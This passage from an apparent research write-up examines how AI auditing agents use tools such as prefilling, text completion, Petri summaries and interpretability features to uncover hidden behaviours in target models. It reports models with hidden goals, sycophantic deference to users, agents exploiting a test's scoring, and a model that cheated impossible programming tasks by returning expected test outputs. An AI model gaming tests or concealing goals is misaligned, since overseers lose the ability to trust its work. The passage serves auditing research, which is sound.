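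### What the investigators' transcripts showed

In the table, text completion seemed to help only when a second model wrote the prompts, and adding it to chat did not change the success rate. But in the transcripts, the investigator never used the tool in two thirds of the sessions that offered it, which may explain the result. The success rate measured the investigator's habits as much as the tool's usefulness.

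The investigator did use prefilling, but often wasted it by making the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. Reading transcripts had already revealed agents that exploited a test's scoring, and here it also revealed agents that failed to make good use of their tools, a problem that likewise doesn't show up in a success rate.

Petri's summaries helped the investigator recognise models that defer to users' mistakes, which it found in 41 of 64 sessions instead of 17. But they did harm in another way, reducing the number of sessions in which it found a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 of 64 to 37. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to ask about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which investigators without the summaries almost never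 raised. The average fell by less than five points, which hid a large gain on one behaviour and a large loss on another.

In AuditBench, investigators with a good interpretability tool often couldn't understand what it showed them, whereas Wentworth had predicted that a lack of such tools would hold back AI research. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy.
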